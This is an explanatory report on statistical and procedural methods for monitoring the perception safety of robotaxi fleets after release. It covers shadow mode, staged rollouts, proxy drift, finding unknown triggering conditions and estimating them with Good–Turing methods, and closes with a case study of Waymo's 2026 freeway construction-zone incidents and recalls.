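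The next step can be silent running, also called shadow mode, in which the new version processes live sensor data in the car and the developer logs its output while the old version controls the car. Both versions process data from the same pedestrians in the same light, so only the encounters in which their results differ matter for the comparison. Suppose that in 100,000 encounters, both versions detect the pedestrian late 80 times, only the old one does 20 times, and only the new one does 45 times. If the versions were equally good, the 65 differences would split about evenly, and a split of 45 to 20 is about three standard deviations from even. If the same totals of 125 and 100 late detections came from two separate fleets, they would differ by only 1.7 standard deviations.

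Silent running requires enough computing power in the car for two versions, and comparing their outputs does not reveal a pedestrian whom both miss. It also does not show how the new version's driving would affect its perception. If the new version approached crossings faster, it would have less time to detect people there, but the log contains only the old version's approaches.

A staged rollout fills that gap by running the new version on some of the cars. Software companies call this a canary test. *Anytime-Valid Inference for Multinomial Count Data* (Lindon and Malek, 2020) presents a way to monitor such a test continuously, even when the underlying rate changes through the day. The method uses only which version each event comes from. If 200 of 1,000 cars have the new version and both versions are equally good, each late detection has a 20 percent chance of coming from a new-version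 car. If the new version is twice as bad, the chance is 33 percent. Heavy rain increases the count in both groups, but these percentages stay the same if it increases both versions' rates by the same factor.

If the developer raises an alarm at 20-to-1 odds, detecting a doubled rate this way takes about 60 late detections in total, which 1,000 cars produce in two and a half days. In Lindon and Malek's example, a streaming company took less than a second to detect a bug that affected about 60 percent of devices. Cars produce events far more slowly, so each stage of a rollout has to last longer. *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* (2022) adds a rule for accepting that two versions are approximately equal, which limits how long a test can last.

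The comparison is fair only if the two groups drive in the same conditions. The developer can achieve this by assigning versions to cars at random within each depot and sending both groups over the same routes at the same hours. If the developer first releases the update in a sunny suburb, the new version will look better than it is.

After full release there is no old version left for comparison, so the developer relies on the CUSUM. Starting the score halfway to the limit makes it more sensitive. For the pilot fleet, starting at 3 cuts the average delay in detecting a doubled rate from 13.9 days to 8.5 if the update caused the rise, and shortens the time to a false alarm only from 461 days to 427. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) describes a similar check, in which the company monitors its cars after release to see whether they meet the metrics on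 which it based its approval.

Sources disagree about how much of the old version's record still counts. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* requires evidence for a reliability claim to come from the same software version. It accepts that past trends can give some confidence in a new version, but each version still needs some road testing because reliability can fall as well as rise. The conservative Bayesian method described earlier carries evidence over if the developer can state how likely the new version is to be no worse. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) proposes counting only a weighted part of the old record when a car moves to a different but related environment. At a weight of 30 percent, 69 million miles without a death would count as about 21 million. The developer would still have to justify the 30 percent, and would have little evidence for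 it if the fleet had just arrived in a snowy city.

### When the proxy itself drifts

All the charts and label-free tests above depend on the proxy keeping the same relation to real errors. An update can change that relation, as in this invented example of a fleet before and after a release.

| Per day | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Real late detections | 20 | 40 |
| Share that the proxy catches | 60% | 30% |
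| Correct alarms | 12 | 12 |
| False alarms | 8 | 8 |
| Alarms on the chart | 20 | 20 |

The cars' failure rate can double while the chart stays flat. This could happen if the new version smooths its tracks more heavily, or if retraining makes the camera and lidar detectors miss the same people. No alarm limit would detect the change, because the data on the chart would be the same. The chart can also look worse when the detector improves, because a better detector can have less stable tracks, as RetinaNet did. A developer who trusts the chart might then withdraw an improvement.

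The developer can check whether the proxy's sensitivity has changed by auditing it again, including a random sample of the driving it did not flag. A sensible schedule would repeat the audit for every release that changes perception, every new city and each season. With 40 confirmed errors, the developer can measure a sensitivity of 60 percent to within about 15 percentage points, enough to detect a fall to 30 percent. If errors occur in one of every 1,000 encounters, finding 40 takes about 40,000 randomly chosen encounters, though a stratified audit needs fewer.

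Between audits, the developer can continuously label a small random sample. The monitor that Zhang and colleagues tested can combine this sample with machine labels, but they allowed a 25 percent chance of a false alarm, which is high for a fleet, and errors in their experiments were much more common than late detections. A simpler option is to label 100 random encounters a day, which gives an average of 0.7 late detections a week at the normal rate. The pilot fleet's CUSUM then works unchanged with weeks in place of days. It would take about 14 weeks to detect a doubled rate, far longer than a chart of the proxy would take, but a change in the proxy could not hide the rise.

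## Whether field feedback can find unknown triggering conditions

A chart can show that late detections have doubled, but engineers still have to find out why. The cause may be a triggering condition that no test dataset contained and nobody at the company had thought of. Developers hope that a fleet in service will reveal such conditions, ideally before anyone is hurt.

### Known and unknown scenarios in ISO 21448

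ISO 21448 calls the weakness that a triggering condition exposes a "functional insufficiency". ISO (2022) gives the example of emergency braking software that mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead because its perception is not accurate enough.

The standard sorts scenarios into four areas, according to whether they cause hazardous behaviour and whether the developer knows about them.

| | Hazardous | Not hazardous |
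|---|---|---|
| Known | Area 2: evaluate the risk and reduce it by changing the system | Area 1: no further action needed |
| Unknown | Area 3: find such scenarios and argue that the remaining risk is low | Area 4: harmless, but nobody has confirmed it |

For the company whose robotaxi hit an articulated bus, following such a bus was in area 3 until the crash and in area 2 afterwards. If the fix worked, that scenario is now in area 1. Reichenbächer, Hipp and Bringmann (2024), in *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data*, stress that an area's size represents the number of scenarios in it, not their risk. For example, a thousand unknown scenarios that each occur once a century may matter less than one that occurs every week.

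The developer must define a process for monitoring vehicles in the field before selling them, and carry it out during operation. The risk evaluation may have to change if monitoring uncovers a new hazard or triggering condition, or if an assumption about the environment or traffic rules no longer holds. Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025) add in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* that the process includes checking how accurate the estimate of remaining risk at release was. They also reviewed ways to shorten field testing and found none that could fully replace it.

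Koopman and Wagner mention that the standard's 2019 predecessor already had a section on field monitoring. The 2022 edition gave the operation phase its own clause, Clause 13, and extended the scope to all levels of automation. ISO marked the standard for revision in October 2025.

The standard does not explain how to measure area 3. According to *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023), a review of methods for generating test scenarios, the standard suggests 16 ways to evaluate the remaining risk but no way to determine how many hazardous scenarios there are or how often they occur. Koopman and Widen observe that the standard also assumes developers can write complete enough specifications before deployment. If they can't, safety depends much more on what developers learn from the fleet afterwards.

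### What has to go right

Field feedback removes an unknown condition only if all of these are true:

1. The condition occurs while the fleet is driving.
2. It disturbs something that the developer measures.
3. The car keeps the recording.
4. An analyst identifies the condition.
5. The fix works whenever the condition recurs, not just on that recording.

A large fleet meets rare conditions more often than a small one. Koopman and Wagner imagine a developer who collects 100 million miles of road data before release. About 37 percent of the conditions that occur once per 100 million miles would be missing from that data. If there are 1,000 such conditions, the cars would meet one of the missing ones about every 270,000 miles, or twice a day at Waymo's current pace. But a fleet can meet only the conditions that exist where it drives, so cars in Phoenix will reveal very little about black ice.

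Whether field data reveal a triggering condition depends on what the developer measures. Before the articulated-bus crash, an indicator based on tracks could have looked normal each time a car followed such a bus, because the software tracked only the front half and that track may have been steady. A count of detections in the car's path that were not assigned to any track would have been more likely to flag those earlier encounters.

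Some triggering conditions produce no anomaly in the object list. Koopman's *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* compares a pedestrian resting a hand on the pole of a stop sign with a construction worker holding a stop sign on a loose pole. In the first scene, the car should stop, let the person cross and drive on. In the second, it has to wait until the worker turns the sign to "slow". Both scenes contain a person, a pole and a stop sign, and the software could detect all of them correctly and still drive off too early. Monitoring flicker, low confidence and sensor disagreement would not expose this error, nor would it expose a pedestrian whom every sensor misses.

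### Choosing what to upload

A fleet records far more data than it can upload, so the developer has to decide in advance which moments each car should keep.

The oldest method uses a list of rules, called triggers, to decide which data to collect. In a 2021 conference talk, Andrej Karpathy, then Tesla's head of AI, described more than 200 triggers that Tesla had used to collect video from customers' cars. They included disagreement between radar and camera, jittering bounding boxes and flickering detections. Reichenbächer and colleagues list other examples from ISO 21448: an emergency reaction by the system, an unexpected takeover by the driver, and a stop because the car could not complete its trip. Such triggers react to symptoms, so they can capture a condition that nobody has thought of.

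Reichenbächer and colleagues propose that cars send a compact summary of each drive. One polynomial with six coefficients can describe how a nearby vehicle moves during a manoeuvre. Summaries from a fleet could show how often each scenario occurs, which developers need to calculate exposure. But the summary contains only what the car perceived, so engineers can't use it to check whether the car missed an object.

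Novelty search looks for unusual content. For *The Blind Spot of Adaptation* (2026), researchers had a language model extract the elements of each scene from written descriptions. They scored each element by its inverse document frequency, a measure that usually takes this form:

rarity = ln(total number of scenes / scenes that contain the element)

An element that appears in 10 of 100,000 scenes scores 9.2, and an element that appears in 40,000 of them scores 0.9. The researchers ranked the scenes, checked them by hand and kept 1,000. A scene like the one with the construction worker could score low because its elements are all common. Koopman defines an edge case as anything under-represented in the training data, however common it is on the road. High-visibility vests would qualify if the training drives had avoided construction zones. A developer should therefore calculate rarity against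 the training data, not the fleet's ordinary driving.

Vision-language models, which analyse images and text together, can evaluate a whole scene. *nuReasoning* (2026) used Gemini 3.1 Pro to examine 30-second clips from logs that had already passed a first filter. The model described the scene and the car's behaviour, identified anything unusual, assessed whether it had influenced the car, and then scored the clip from 1 to 10. A clip counted as valuable only if the unusual element had clearly changed what the car did, for example by making it brake or swerve.

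That rule is reasonable for a dataset about driving decisions, but it would work poorly for finding misses. A car that fails to detect a fallen cyclist doesn't brake or swerve, so the clip would not qualify. The model also received only one front-camera frame per second, which is too infrequent to show a brief gap in a track.

To build *WOD-E2E* (2025), a public dataset of difficult scenes, Waymo used rules and models to search logs covering millions of miles. The scenes are sorted into 11 categories, such as construction, debris and special vehicles. One category holds scenes that people selected by hand. An unknown condition would probably end up in another, which holds scenes that fit nowhere else.

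*SMc2f* (2026) presents a way to search driving logs using a typed description. The public challenge for this task has 1,000 logs of 15 seconds each, or about four hours of driving. A condition that occurs once per million kilometres would almost certainly be absent from the challenge, so a good score on it doesn't show that a method can find rare events in a fleet's archive.

| Method | Can it find a condition nobody has named? | What it tends to leave out |
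|---|---|---|
| Trigger based on a symptom | Yes | Errors without that symptom |
| Rarity score | Yes, if the description mentions it | Unusual combinations of common things |
| Vision-language model that looks for changed behaviour | Yes | Objects the car did not react to |
| Search by description | Rarely, because someone has to describe it | Anything nobody asks about |
| Random sample | Yes | Almost every rare condition |

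The last row follows from arithmetic. A developer who labels 100 random encounters a day would take about 27 years, on average, to find a condition that occurs once per million encounters.

Methods that use language models search recordings the company already has, so the car still needs a trigger for saving them. Search by description is most useful after engineers have discovered a problem. If they know that the software has trouble with articulated buses, for example, they can retrieve every stored encounter with one and see how often the software missed the rear half.

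Published yields are hard to compare because they measure different things. Most of the cases that Kang and colleagues' rules flagged were real detector errors, but a real error can have a known cause. A better measure of discovery is how often analysts identify a new triggering condition in the recordings they receive.

### Putting a name to the condition

Adee, Gansch and colleagues (2023) measured this for a lidar detector in *Discovery of Perception Performance Limiting Triggering Conditions in Automated Driving*. They drove a car with four lidars, mostly on European highways, and labelled what was there. Experts then drew a Bayesian network, a diagram of causes and effects with a probability for each combination. It included the conditions they already believed could cause misses, such as partly hidden objects and reflections from a wet road.

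The researchers learned the probabilities from 80 percent of the data and searched the rest for unusual scenes. For each object, they calculated what share of the training data had an outcome at least as improbable under the network. They flagged a scene if more than 5 percent of its objects were among the most improbable 5 percent. This selected 3.7 percent of the test scenes on average, few enough for people to review.

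Experts examined 62 scenes with surprising misses. They could suggest a new triggering condition in 33 and found no explanation in the other 29. They most often suggested dense traffic and the dimensions of the vehicles, each in 20 scenes. They also suggested cars loaded on a trailer in five scenes. In eight scenes they suggested errors in the ground truth, so some of the 33 may not have involved a perception failure.

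To test a suggestion, the researchers added it to the network and checked whether the number of surprising scenes fell.

| Suggested condition | Change in scenes with surprising misses | Experts' conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic density | −25% | Accepted |
| Highway or urban road | −4% | Inconclusive |
| Whether the vehicle was parked, stopped or moving | +29% | Rejected |

The urban result was inconclusive because only 863 data points came from urban roads, compared with 199,645 from highways. The researchers could not test the condition of cars on trailers because the dataset had no labels for it. This seriously limits discovery, since a new condition will rarely have labels and engineers would have to add them afterward.

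Adee and colleagues already mention in their introduction that traffic density, the condition the experts accepted, may affect lidar. The experiment therefore shows that the method can recover a plausible cause that the experts had left out of the diagram. It is still unknown whether the method can find a cause that nobody would have guessed. The method also requires labelled misses, which a fleet lacks, though a developer could try it with late detections confirmed by the car's own later observations.

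Another approach is to provoke errors in recordings. *Dealing with Edge Cases in Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (2019), a page of Koopman's posts on rare events, describes a tool called Hologram that adds modest noise to video and looks for perception failures. If slight noise makes a pedestrian disappear from the object list, the detector was probably close to missing her without it. The tool needs no labels and has found misses that depend on context. In separate remarks, Koopman recalls a hazard that few engineers would have listed. His team found that an early perception system had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because its training data included neither rain nor construction zones.

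Ratiu and colleagues treat a violation without a conclusive cause, such as those in the 29 unexplained scenes, as a sign that the system needs better diagnostics. A developer might respond by saving more raw data before each trigger, or by recording every module's output, not just the final object list.

### Estimating how many causes are still unseen

Once analysts have sorted events by cause, they can estimate how often the next event will have a cause they haven't seen before. The method is called Good–Turing estimation, after the statistician I. J. Good, who published it in 1953, and Alan Turing, who had the original idea:

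chance of a new cause ≈ causes seen exactly once / events investigated

Suppose analysts have investigated 200 events and 30 causes appear only once. The chance that the next event has a new cause is about 30/200, or 15 percent. This estimate treats each of the 200 events in turn as if it had arrived last. Its cause would then have been new only if none of the other 199 events shared it, which is true of 30 events.

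The estimate is approximate, with a 95 percent range of roughly 8 to 22 percent if another 15 causes appeared exactly twice. The developer can also convert the estimate into a rate. If the 200 events occurred over 20 million kilometres, an event with a new cause should occur about every 670,000 kilometres, or every three to four days for 1,000 cars that each drive 200 kilometres a day.

*Surprise Metrics (Metrics Episode 12)* (2020) recommends tracking a similar rate before deployment. The idea comes from software testing, where for more than 40 years engineers have used the rate at which they find new bugs to predict how many remain. A "surprise" is a gap in the requirements or an unexpected feature of the world, not an ordinary programming mistake. If surprises arrive every hour in testing, they will probably keep arriving that often after release. The post adds the important condition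 that the company must really be looking for surprises.

How analysts sort events can easily distort the estimate. If they assign every late detection after sunset to "low light", few causes will appear only once and the estimate will approach zero, although nobody has learned anything. Treating each street corner as a separate cause has the opposite effect, because nearly every event will look new. Several cars that enter the same road closure on one evening should count as one event, because otherwise a cause that has occurred only once will look familiar. Leaving out unexplained events can also make the estimate too low. If analysts had investigated 40 more events without finding a cause, and each had a different, new cause, including them would raise the estimate from 15 to 29 percent.

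More fundamentally, the 200 events include only those that the indicators detected. Suppose that in the same period there were 50 undetected dangerous errors in which every sensor missed a pedestrian, and that engineers don't know the cause of any of them. The chance that the next dangerous error has an unknown cause would then be (0.15 × 200 + 50)/250, or 32 percent, but the developer would still calculate 15 percent. The estimate could fall to zero while those errors continued.

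### Whether fixing known causes lowers the total

Koopman has argued since 2018 that finding and fixing causes one at a time may barely improve safety, even if many are fixed, because rare events on the road probably have a *heavy tail*. This means that there are a huge number of different kinds, each very unlikely, which together make up a large share of the risk.

Good–Turing estimation partly tests this argument. If the developer successfully fixes every cause seen so far, the remaining rate is the rate of events with new causes. In the example above, that is 15 percent of the original rate, so the fixes would be very worthwhile. If 160 of the 200 events had one-off causes, fixing every cause seen so far would lower the rate by only 20 percent, and Koopman would be right about that fleet. The test covers only events that the indicators catch.

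A possible reply is that large fleets find rare causes sooner. The invented example below shows how far this helps. It has three groups of causes, and each group produces 1,000 events per 100 million kilometres:

- 10 causes that each occur once per million kilometres
- 1,000 causes that each occur once per 100 million kilometres
- 100,000 causes that each occur once per 10 billion kilometres

Each car drives 200 kilometres a day for a year, and engineers fix every cause the first time it occurs.

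| Cars | Event rate after a year, compared with the start | Events per year at the new rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 64% | 140 |
| 1,000 | 49% | 1,100 |
| 10,000 | 31% | 6,800 |
| 100,000 | 16% | 35,000 |

Each tenfold increase in the fleet removes another 15 to 18 percentage points. The rate per kilometre falls steadily, but the number of events per year rises because the cars drive more, so both sides of the argument are partly right. The example also makes the optimistic assumption that every occurrence leads to a fix. If only one in ten does, a fleet of 1,000 cars will do no better than the 100 cars in the table.

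Fixes that cover many causes at once can make a bigger difference. Suppose the 100,000 rarest causes form 1,000 families of 100, and fixing one member fixes the whole family. For those causes, this has the same effect as making the fleet 100 times larger. The event rate for 1,000 cars would fall to 32 percent instead of 49 percent. Uber made a fix of this type after the Tempe crash when it decided to keep an object's earlier positions, which should help with any object the classifier is unsure about.

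It is doubtful that most fixes are so general. *What's Hard About Long Tails?*, a forum post, argues that the remaining failures in a mature system come from interactions among several parts. It counts 100^6, or a trillion, places for problems to occur in a system with 100 subsystems, any six of which can interact. That figure counts the same six subsystems many times. There are about 1.2 billion distinct sets of six, which is still far too many to fix individually, but many of them could share a weakness that one change would remove.

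Retraining a neural network is a less predictable fix. Koopman cites a March 2026 *Wired* report that a school district tried to help train Waymo's cars to stop for school buses, without success. He speculates that unwanted behavior is harder to correct in systems trained end to end, in which one network learns the whole task from sensor data to driving. A network can also lose earlier skills when engineers train it on new examples. *The Blind Spot of Adaptation* built its 1,000 rare scenes to measure this problem.

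Koopman also warned in earlier posts that fixes can introduce new faults. He criticised the habit of discounting each failure once engineers have explained it, since by that reasoning no number of failures would count against the system. A developer who claims that a fix is general should test it on recordings of related conditions that the engineers did not use for training.

Koopman now thinks developers are unlikely to solve the heavy-tail problem in the foreseeable future, and that remote assistants will have to handle many of the remaining cases. This requires the car to detect when it needs help. Machine-learning systems tend to be overconfident in unfamiliar situations, so the car may well fail to request help in a condition that the indicators have missed.

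### Whether diagnosis or harm comes first

Each time an unknown condition occurs, engineers may identify it and somebody may get hurt. Let d be the probability that an occurrence leads to a diagnosis and h the probability that it leads to harm. If both are small, the chance that harm comes first is about:

h / (h + d)

| Invented example | Diagnosis per occurrence (d) | Harm per occurrence (h) | Chance that harm comes first |
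|---|---|---|---|
| Cars on a trailer make tracks flicker | 20% | 0.1% | 0.5% |
| The software ignores part of a long vehicle | 2% | 2% | 50% |
| Every sensor misses a pedestrian | 0% | 1% | 100% |

Fleet size doesn't appear in the formula because a larger fleet reaches both the first diagnosis and the first injury sooner, by the same factor. It helps to raise d, by measuring more things and investigating more of the events, or to lower h, for instance by driving more slowly.

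Once engineers have diagnosed the problem, a large fleet leaves them less time to fix it, as with any worsening indicator, so the company may have to restrict where the cars drive until the fix is ready.

The formula also assumes that occurrences are spread out over time. Koopman's posts give examples of conditions that affect many cars at once, such as a blizzard or Halloween costumes. If a detector can't recognise people in costume, a fleet could meet hundreds of them in one evening, before an analyst has opened the first recording. Developers have to look for such conditions in advance, using the calendar and the weather forecast.

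Before harm occurs, field feedback can find only those triggering conditions that recur, usually pass without consequence, and disturb something the developer records. Glare that interrupts object tracks is a good candidate, as is an unusual vehicle that the lidar detects and the camera doesn't. Most published methods work on conditions of this kind.

Some triggering conditions are discovered only when they cause harm. If all the sensors miss a pedestrian, the first evidence may be the impact. Sometimes the condition itself begins with an injury. Koopman and Widen describe a robotaxi that struck a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. The robotaxi stopped, lost track of her and pulled over, dragging her underneath. The fleet's records were unlikely to include a harmless version of that event, so engineers would have had to anticipate it and try it in simulation or with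 a dummy on a test track.

Some triggering conditions go unnoticed even when they cause harm. For example, a cyclist may swerve to avoid a car that never detected her, and fall without touching it. The car's log will contain nothing unusual, so the company will learn of the error only if she complains or someone else's camera recorded the fall.

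## From an alarm to a fix: Waymo and freeway construction zones in 2026

Between April and November 2026, at least 24 Waymo robotaxis drove into freeway construction zones or lanes closed for construction. None of them hit anything. Waymo restricted freeway driving three times and changed its software, but cars kept entering closures afterwards. Its recall filings document much of this, including Waymo's response to each group of events.

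A developer who receives an alarm first decides how urgent it is, a step called triage. Analysts then look for the cause. The developer can restrict where or when its cars drive, which protects people even before anyone understands the problem. Engineers change the software or the operating procedures, and the developer checks whether the event recurs. If it does, the process starts again.

### Thirteen cars in April and May

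On 11 April 2026, a Waymo car in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into a planned freeway construction zone. Five more did the same on 19 April. Waymo reported these dates to NHTSA in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). The company's Field Safety Committee began reviewing the events on 20 April, nine days after the first. The report doesn't include the date Waymo learned of the first event, so the delay could have been in noticing it or in deciding that it mattered.

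The committee restricted freeway driving until the company had improved how its cars recognised and responded to closures. The restriction applied to Phoenix, according to The American Bazaar's *Waymo recalls nearly 4000 robotaxis over risk of entering highway construction zones* (2026). On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones and into freeway lanes with active construction. The committee met the next day and restricted freeway driving again, this time until engineers had found and addressed the root causes.

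A car that enters a closure poses the same danger to road workers whether the closure is marked with ramp signs or lane cones. An indicator that included every such entry, however the closure was marked, would have counted all 13 cars together. An analyst could still reasonably treat the signs and cones as separate triggering conditions that need separate fixes.

Finding the causes and changing the software took longer than imposing the restriction. On 1 June, Waymo's Safety Board asked for more information about how the cars behaved around construction zones, and on 8 June it decided on a recall, a formal notice to the regulator of a safety defect. Waymo owned all 3,871 affected cars, so it could update them itself. It began updating them on 16 June, four weeks after the second restriction, and finished by 29 June. The restriction gave engineers time to work without exposing road crews to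 the unfixed software, but the driverless fleet also collected little new evidence about closures as a result.

### Only partly a perception failure

Waymo told NHTSA that its cars could enter construction zones because they failed to recognise the zone, because they wrongly gave priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. Only the first is a perception error. If a car recognises a closure but enters it to avoid a merging lorry, for example, the error may be in its planning rather than its perception.

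| | Car does not recognise the zone | Car gives another hazard priority |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of failure | Perception | Planning |
| What the log might contain | An ordinary open lane | A closed lane and a planned path into it |
| Possible indicator | Entries into closures listed by road authorities | Planned paths that cross a recognised closure |
| Matching part of the June remedy | Better recognition of construction zones | Higher priority for construction zones |

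The filing doesn't break down the seven Bay Area entries by cause. This matters for monitoring because an indicator based on missed cones or signs would not capture cases where a car recognised them and drove through anyway. A developer who fixed only the detector could see that indicator improve while entries continued.

In the version of the report it sent to NHTSA on 17 June, Waymo promised only software improvements and additional operational protocols. The July amendment gave more detail. Besides the changes in the table, the new software slows the car when it detects that it may be in a construction zone, and responds better to emergency vehicles there. Waymo also changed its operations to identify possible entries into pre-planned zones and to use remote assistance more. Slowing down reduces the harm from an entry, whatever its cause, but only if the car eventually detects that it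 may be in a construction zone.

### Back on the freeway

Waymo told NHTSA that it began resuming freeway operations on 25 June. Holt's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (2026) reported the return at the end of July. Talk 650 KSTE's *Waymo Resumes Freeway Operations After Software Fix* (2026) lists the cities as Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles. The June date may refer to driving without public passengers.

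The entries continued, and Waymo's next recall lists eight between 1 October and 6 November, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). On 5 November, three cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, on Interstate 280 in San Francisco, another car tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic in a rolling roadblock. It drove briefly onto the shoulder before police blocked its way.

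Waymo updated its software on 6 November to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes" (new recall report, quoted in Wilkins, 2026, *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*). Three days later, three more cars entered lanes coned off for construction. Meta-SPIs are meant to catch patterns such as this, in which an event recurs after the response.

On 11 November, California's DMV barred Waymo from driverless operation on the state's freeways. The restriction covers Waymo's deployment and driverless-testing permits, according to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) reports that the DMV called the operations an "imminent hazard" because the vehicles had repeatedly entered active construction zones. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides in its other markets.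 Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* lists five freeway markets in all: the Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin.

Waymo filed two recalls on 19 November. The one for closed freeway lanes, 26E086, covers 4,488 cars with fifth- and sixth-generation systems and had no final remedy at the end of the month. The other concerns police directing traffic by hand. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that it followed a collision in which a car had obeyed an officer's directions before something temporarily blocked the officer from view. Waymo had finished the update for this second recall on 6 November.

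### What a quiet summer could show

The entries counted in the November recall begin on 1 October. If there were none between Waymo's reported return to freeways on 29 July and the end of September, the company went 64 days without one, which could easily have looked like proof that the June remedy worked.

The entries in April and May fell on three dates, an average of 18.5 days apart. At that rate, 64 days would contain about 3.5 dates with an entry, and the chance of none would be 3 percent. But Waymo brought freeway rides back gradually, as Sataua notes. If the fleet met a fifth as many closures per day as in spring, the expected number would fall to 0.7 and the chance of none would rise to 50 percent. A count of days without an entry therefore means little unless the developer also counts the closures the cars passed.

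The same arithmetic applies to Waymo's next return to freeways. California requires Waymo to show that its cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles, according to ABC News' *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026), but no numerical standard has been reported. To support a claim that a car enters at most one in 1,000 closures, for example, Waymo would need about 3,000 encounters without an entry under the 3/T rule. Fifty test cars that each met two closures a night could collect these in a month, although 50 cars passing the same closure would provide much less evidence than 50 different closures.

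*California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that Waymo can still test on freeways with a specialist in the car. The specialist will usually intervene before the car reaches construction workers, so Waymo would have to count those interventions as failures. Otherwise, the software would look safe because the specialist was alert.

### Who noticed, and when a warning was possible

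Waymo did not say in its filing how it discovered the Phoenix entries. For the Bay Area, evidence emerged from inside and outside the company at almost the same time. A passenger posted about one of the rides on 19 May, the day the committee met. *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall* (Barmann, 2026) reproduces the post, in which the passenger describes the car going through cones and speeding away from police.

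In November, a widely shared video showed the attempt to pass the highway patrol. The three entries on 9 November are in Waymo's recall filing but not among the incidents the DMV cited publicly, which suggests Waymo found them itself. The public record has too little detail to show whether Waymo or outsiders usually noticed incidents first.

Outside witnesses are an unreliable safeguard because many of Waymo's cars drive empty, and road crews may not know how to report a car that has already gone. California's new rules for driverless services require reports of collisions, hard braking and immobilisations, but a car can drive through a closure without any of these.

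Waymo could have used published lists of planned closures as a partial source of ground truth. A developer can compare these lists with each car's route and count how often cars entered a closed lane, even if their perception systems reported it as open. The method would have suited the Phoenix zones, which were planned in advance. It misses emergency closures, and it can be wrong if a crew starts late or moves the cones.

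When a car enters a closure, that is a warning of a possible crash, but workers are already at risk by then. The developer could get an earlier warning from closures that cars avoid but recognise late. If cars recognised 950 of 1,000 closures in good time, 45 late and 5 not at all, and entered only those 5, the developer would have nine late recognitions to investigate for every entry. For the planning failure, the developer could count how often the software recognises a closure but only narrowly rejects a path into it.

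Such indicators might have given a warning before 11 April, but nobody outside Waymo can tell whether late recognitions or narrow rejections were common by then. The opportunity was clearer after 19 April, when engineers had 29 days before the Bay Area entries to search recordings from every freeway city for cars that had passed between cones or recognised a closure late. Waymo did not state in its filing whether they did.

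### Few crashes and a recurring hazard

In response to the California restriction, Waymo said the Route 101 entries had caused no collisions or injuries and called the episodes "largely isolated incidents", according to Potter. They are hard to call isolated when at least 11 cars entered closures within six weeks, after a recall for the same behaviour, although some of those cars entered together.

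The company also cites its safety record, reporting 82 percent fewer injury crashes than its human benchmark and 93 percent fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians, in addition to the 95 percent reduction in serious crashes. The data end in June, before the cars entered construction zones in the autumn, but including those incidents would not have made the figures worse, because a car that drives through a construction zone without hitting anyone adds miles but no crash.

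The absence of collisions in the 24 entries is also only weak evidence that the risk was low. Even if the entries had been independent trials, there would have been a 5 percent chance of seeing no collisions with a risk as high as 12 percent per entry. The entries were clustered, which makes the evidence weaker still.

Even a serious hazard in construction zones could go unnoticed in the overall crash rate. If the fleet has 24 entries a year and one in 100 leads to a serious crash, that adds 0.24 serious crashes a year. At Waymo's spring 2026 pace of about 200 million miles a year, its existing record implies a little over two serious crashes a year, and its human benchmark implies about 43. The added crashes would lower the reported reduction from 95 percent to about 94 percent.

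The risk is much more concentrated than this suggests. If each entry lasted half a mile, the 24 entries would cover 12 miles and carry a risk of one serious crash per 50 miles. Across all its driving, Waymo has had about one per 90 million miles. The average can be low even when the risk to a road worker in a closed lane is high, so a safety case needs a claim about construction zones as well as one about crashes overall.

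An average and a recurring hazard can also call for different decisions. A city might reasonably keep a robotaxi service because it prevents many injuries compared with human drivers, but it could also close freeways to the cars until they reliably avoid road crews. California's restriction does roughly this, since it still lets Waymo operate on surface streets.

### School buses and flood water

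Two other Waymo recalls involved cars that detected the hazard and then responded wrongly.

| | Construction zones, 26E035 | School buses, 25E084 | Flooded roads, 26E026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First event in the filing | 11 April 2026 | 22 September 2025 | 20 April 2026 |
| What went wrong | Recognition, priority or both | Car stopped, then drove on too soon | Car detected water but only slowed |
| First response | Restriction | Software change | Restriction |
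| Did the problem recur? | Yes | Yes | No public evidence either way |

The school-bus problem began with a software release dated 20 August 2025, which changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. The software could then treat a car that had stopped for a school bus as blocking the bus, and drive on while the bus's stop arm was still out. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) records that Waymo's field monitoring identified the event on 22 September, about a week after Waymo deployed the release widely. Waymo only later determined that this was the first known case. In October, engineers traced the cause while investigating a rise in the rate of such events.

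An internal indicator evidently worked here, though outsiders were also noticing the problem. NHTSA opened its investigation in October in response to a media report, according to Michigan Public (2025). Waymo decided on the software change on 30 October and finished deploying it on 17 November. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that the company considered its fixes sufficient and declined a request from the Texas authorities to suspend service.

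Cameras on Austin's school buses provided a check independent of Waymo's cars. *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025), an email from NHTSA to Waymo, reports that the school district had documented 19 incidents by 24 November. The Robot Report found in the district's letter that five of them happened after Waymo had assured the district that it had updated the software. Violations continued after the December recall, and the total had reached 23 when Education Week (2026) covered the case. The NTSB is investigating incidents on 12 and 14 January.

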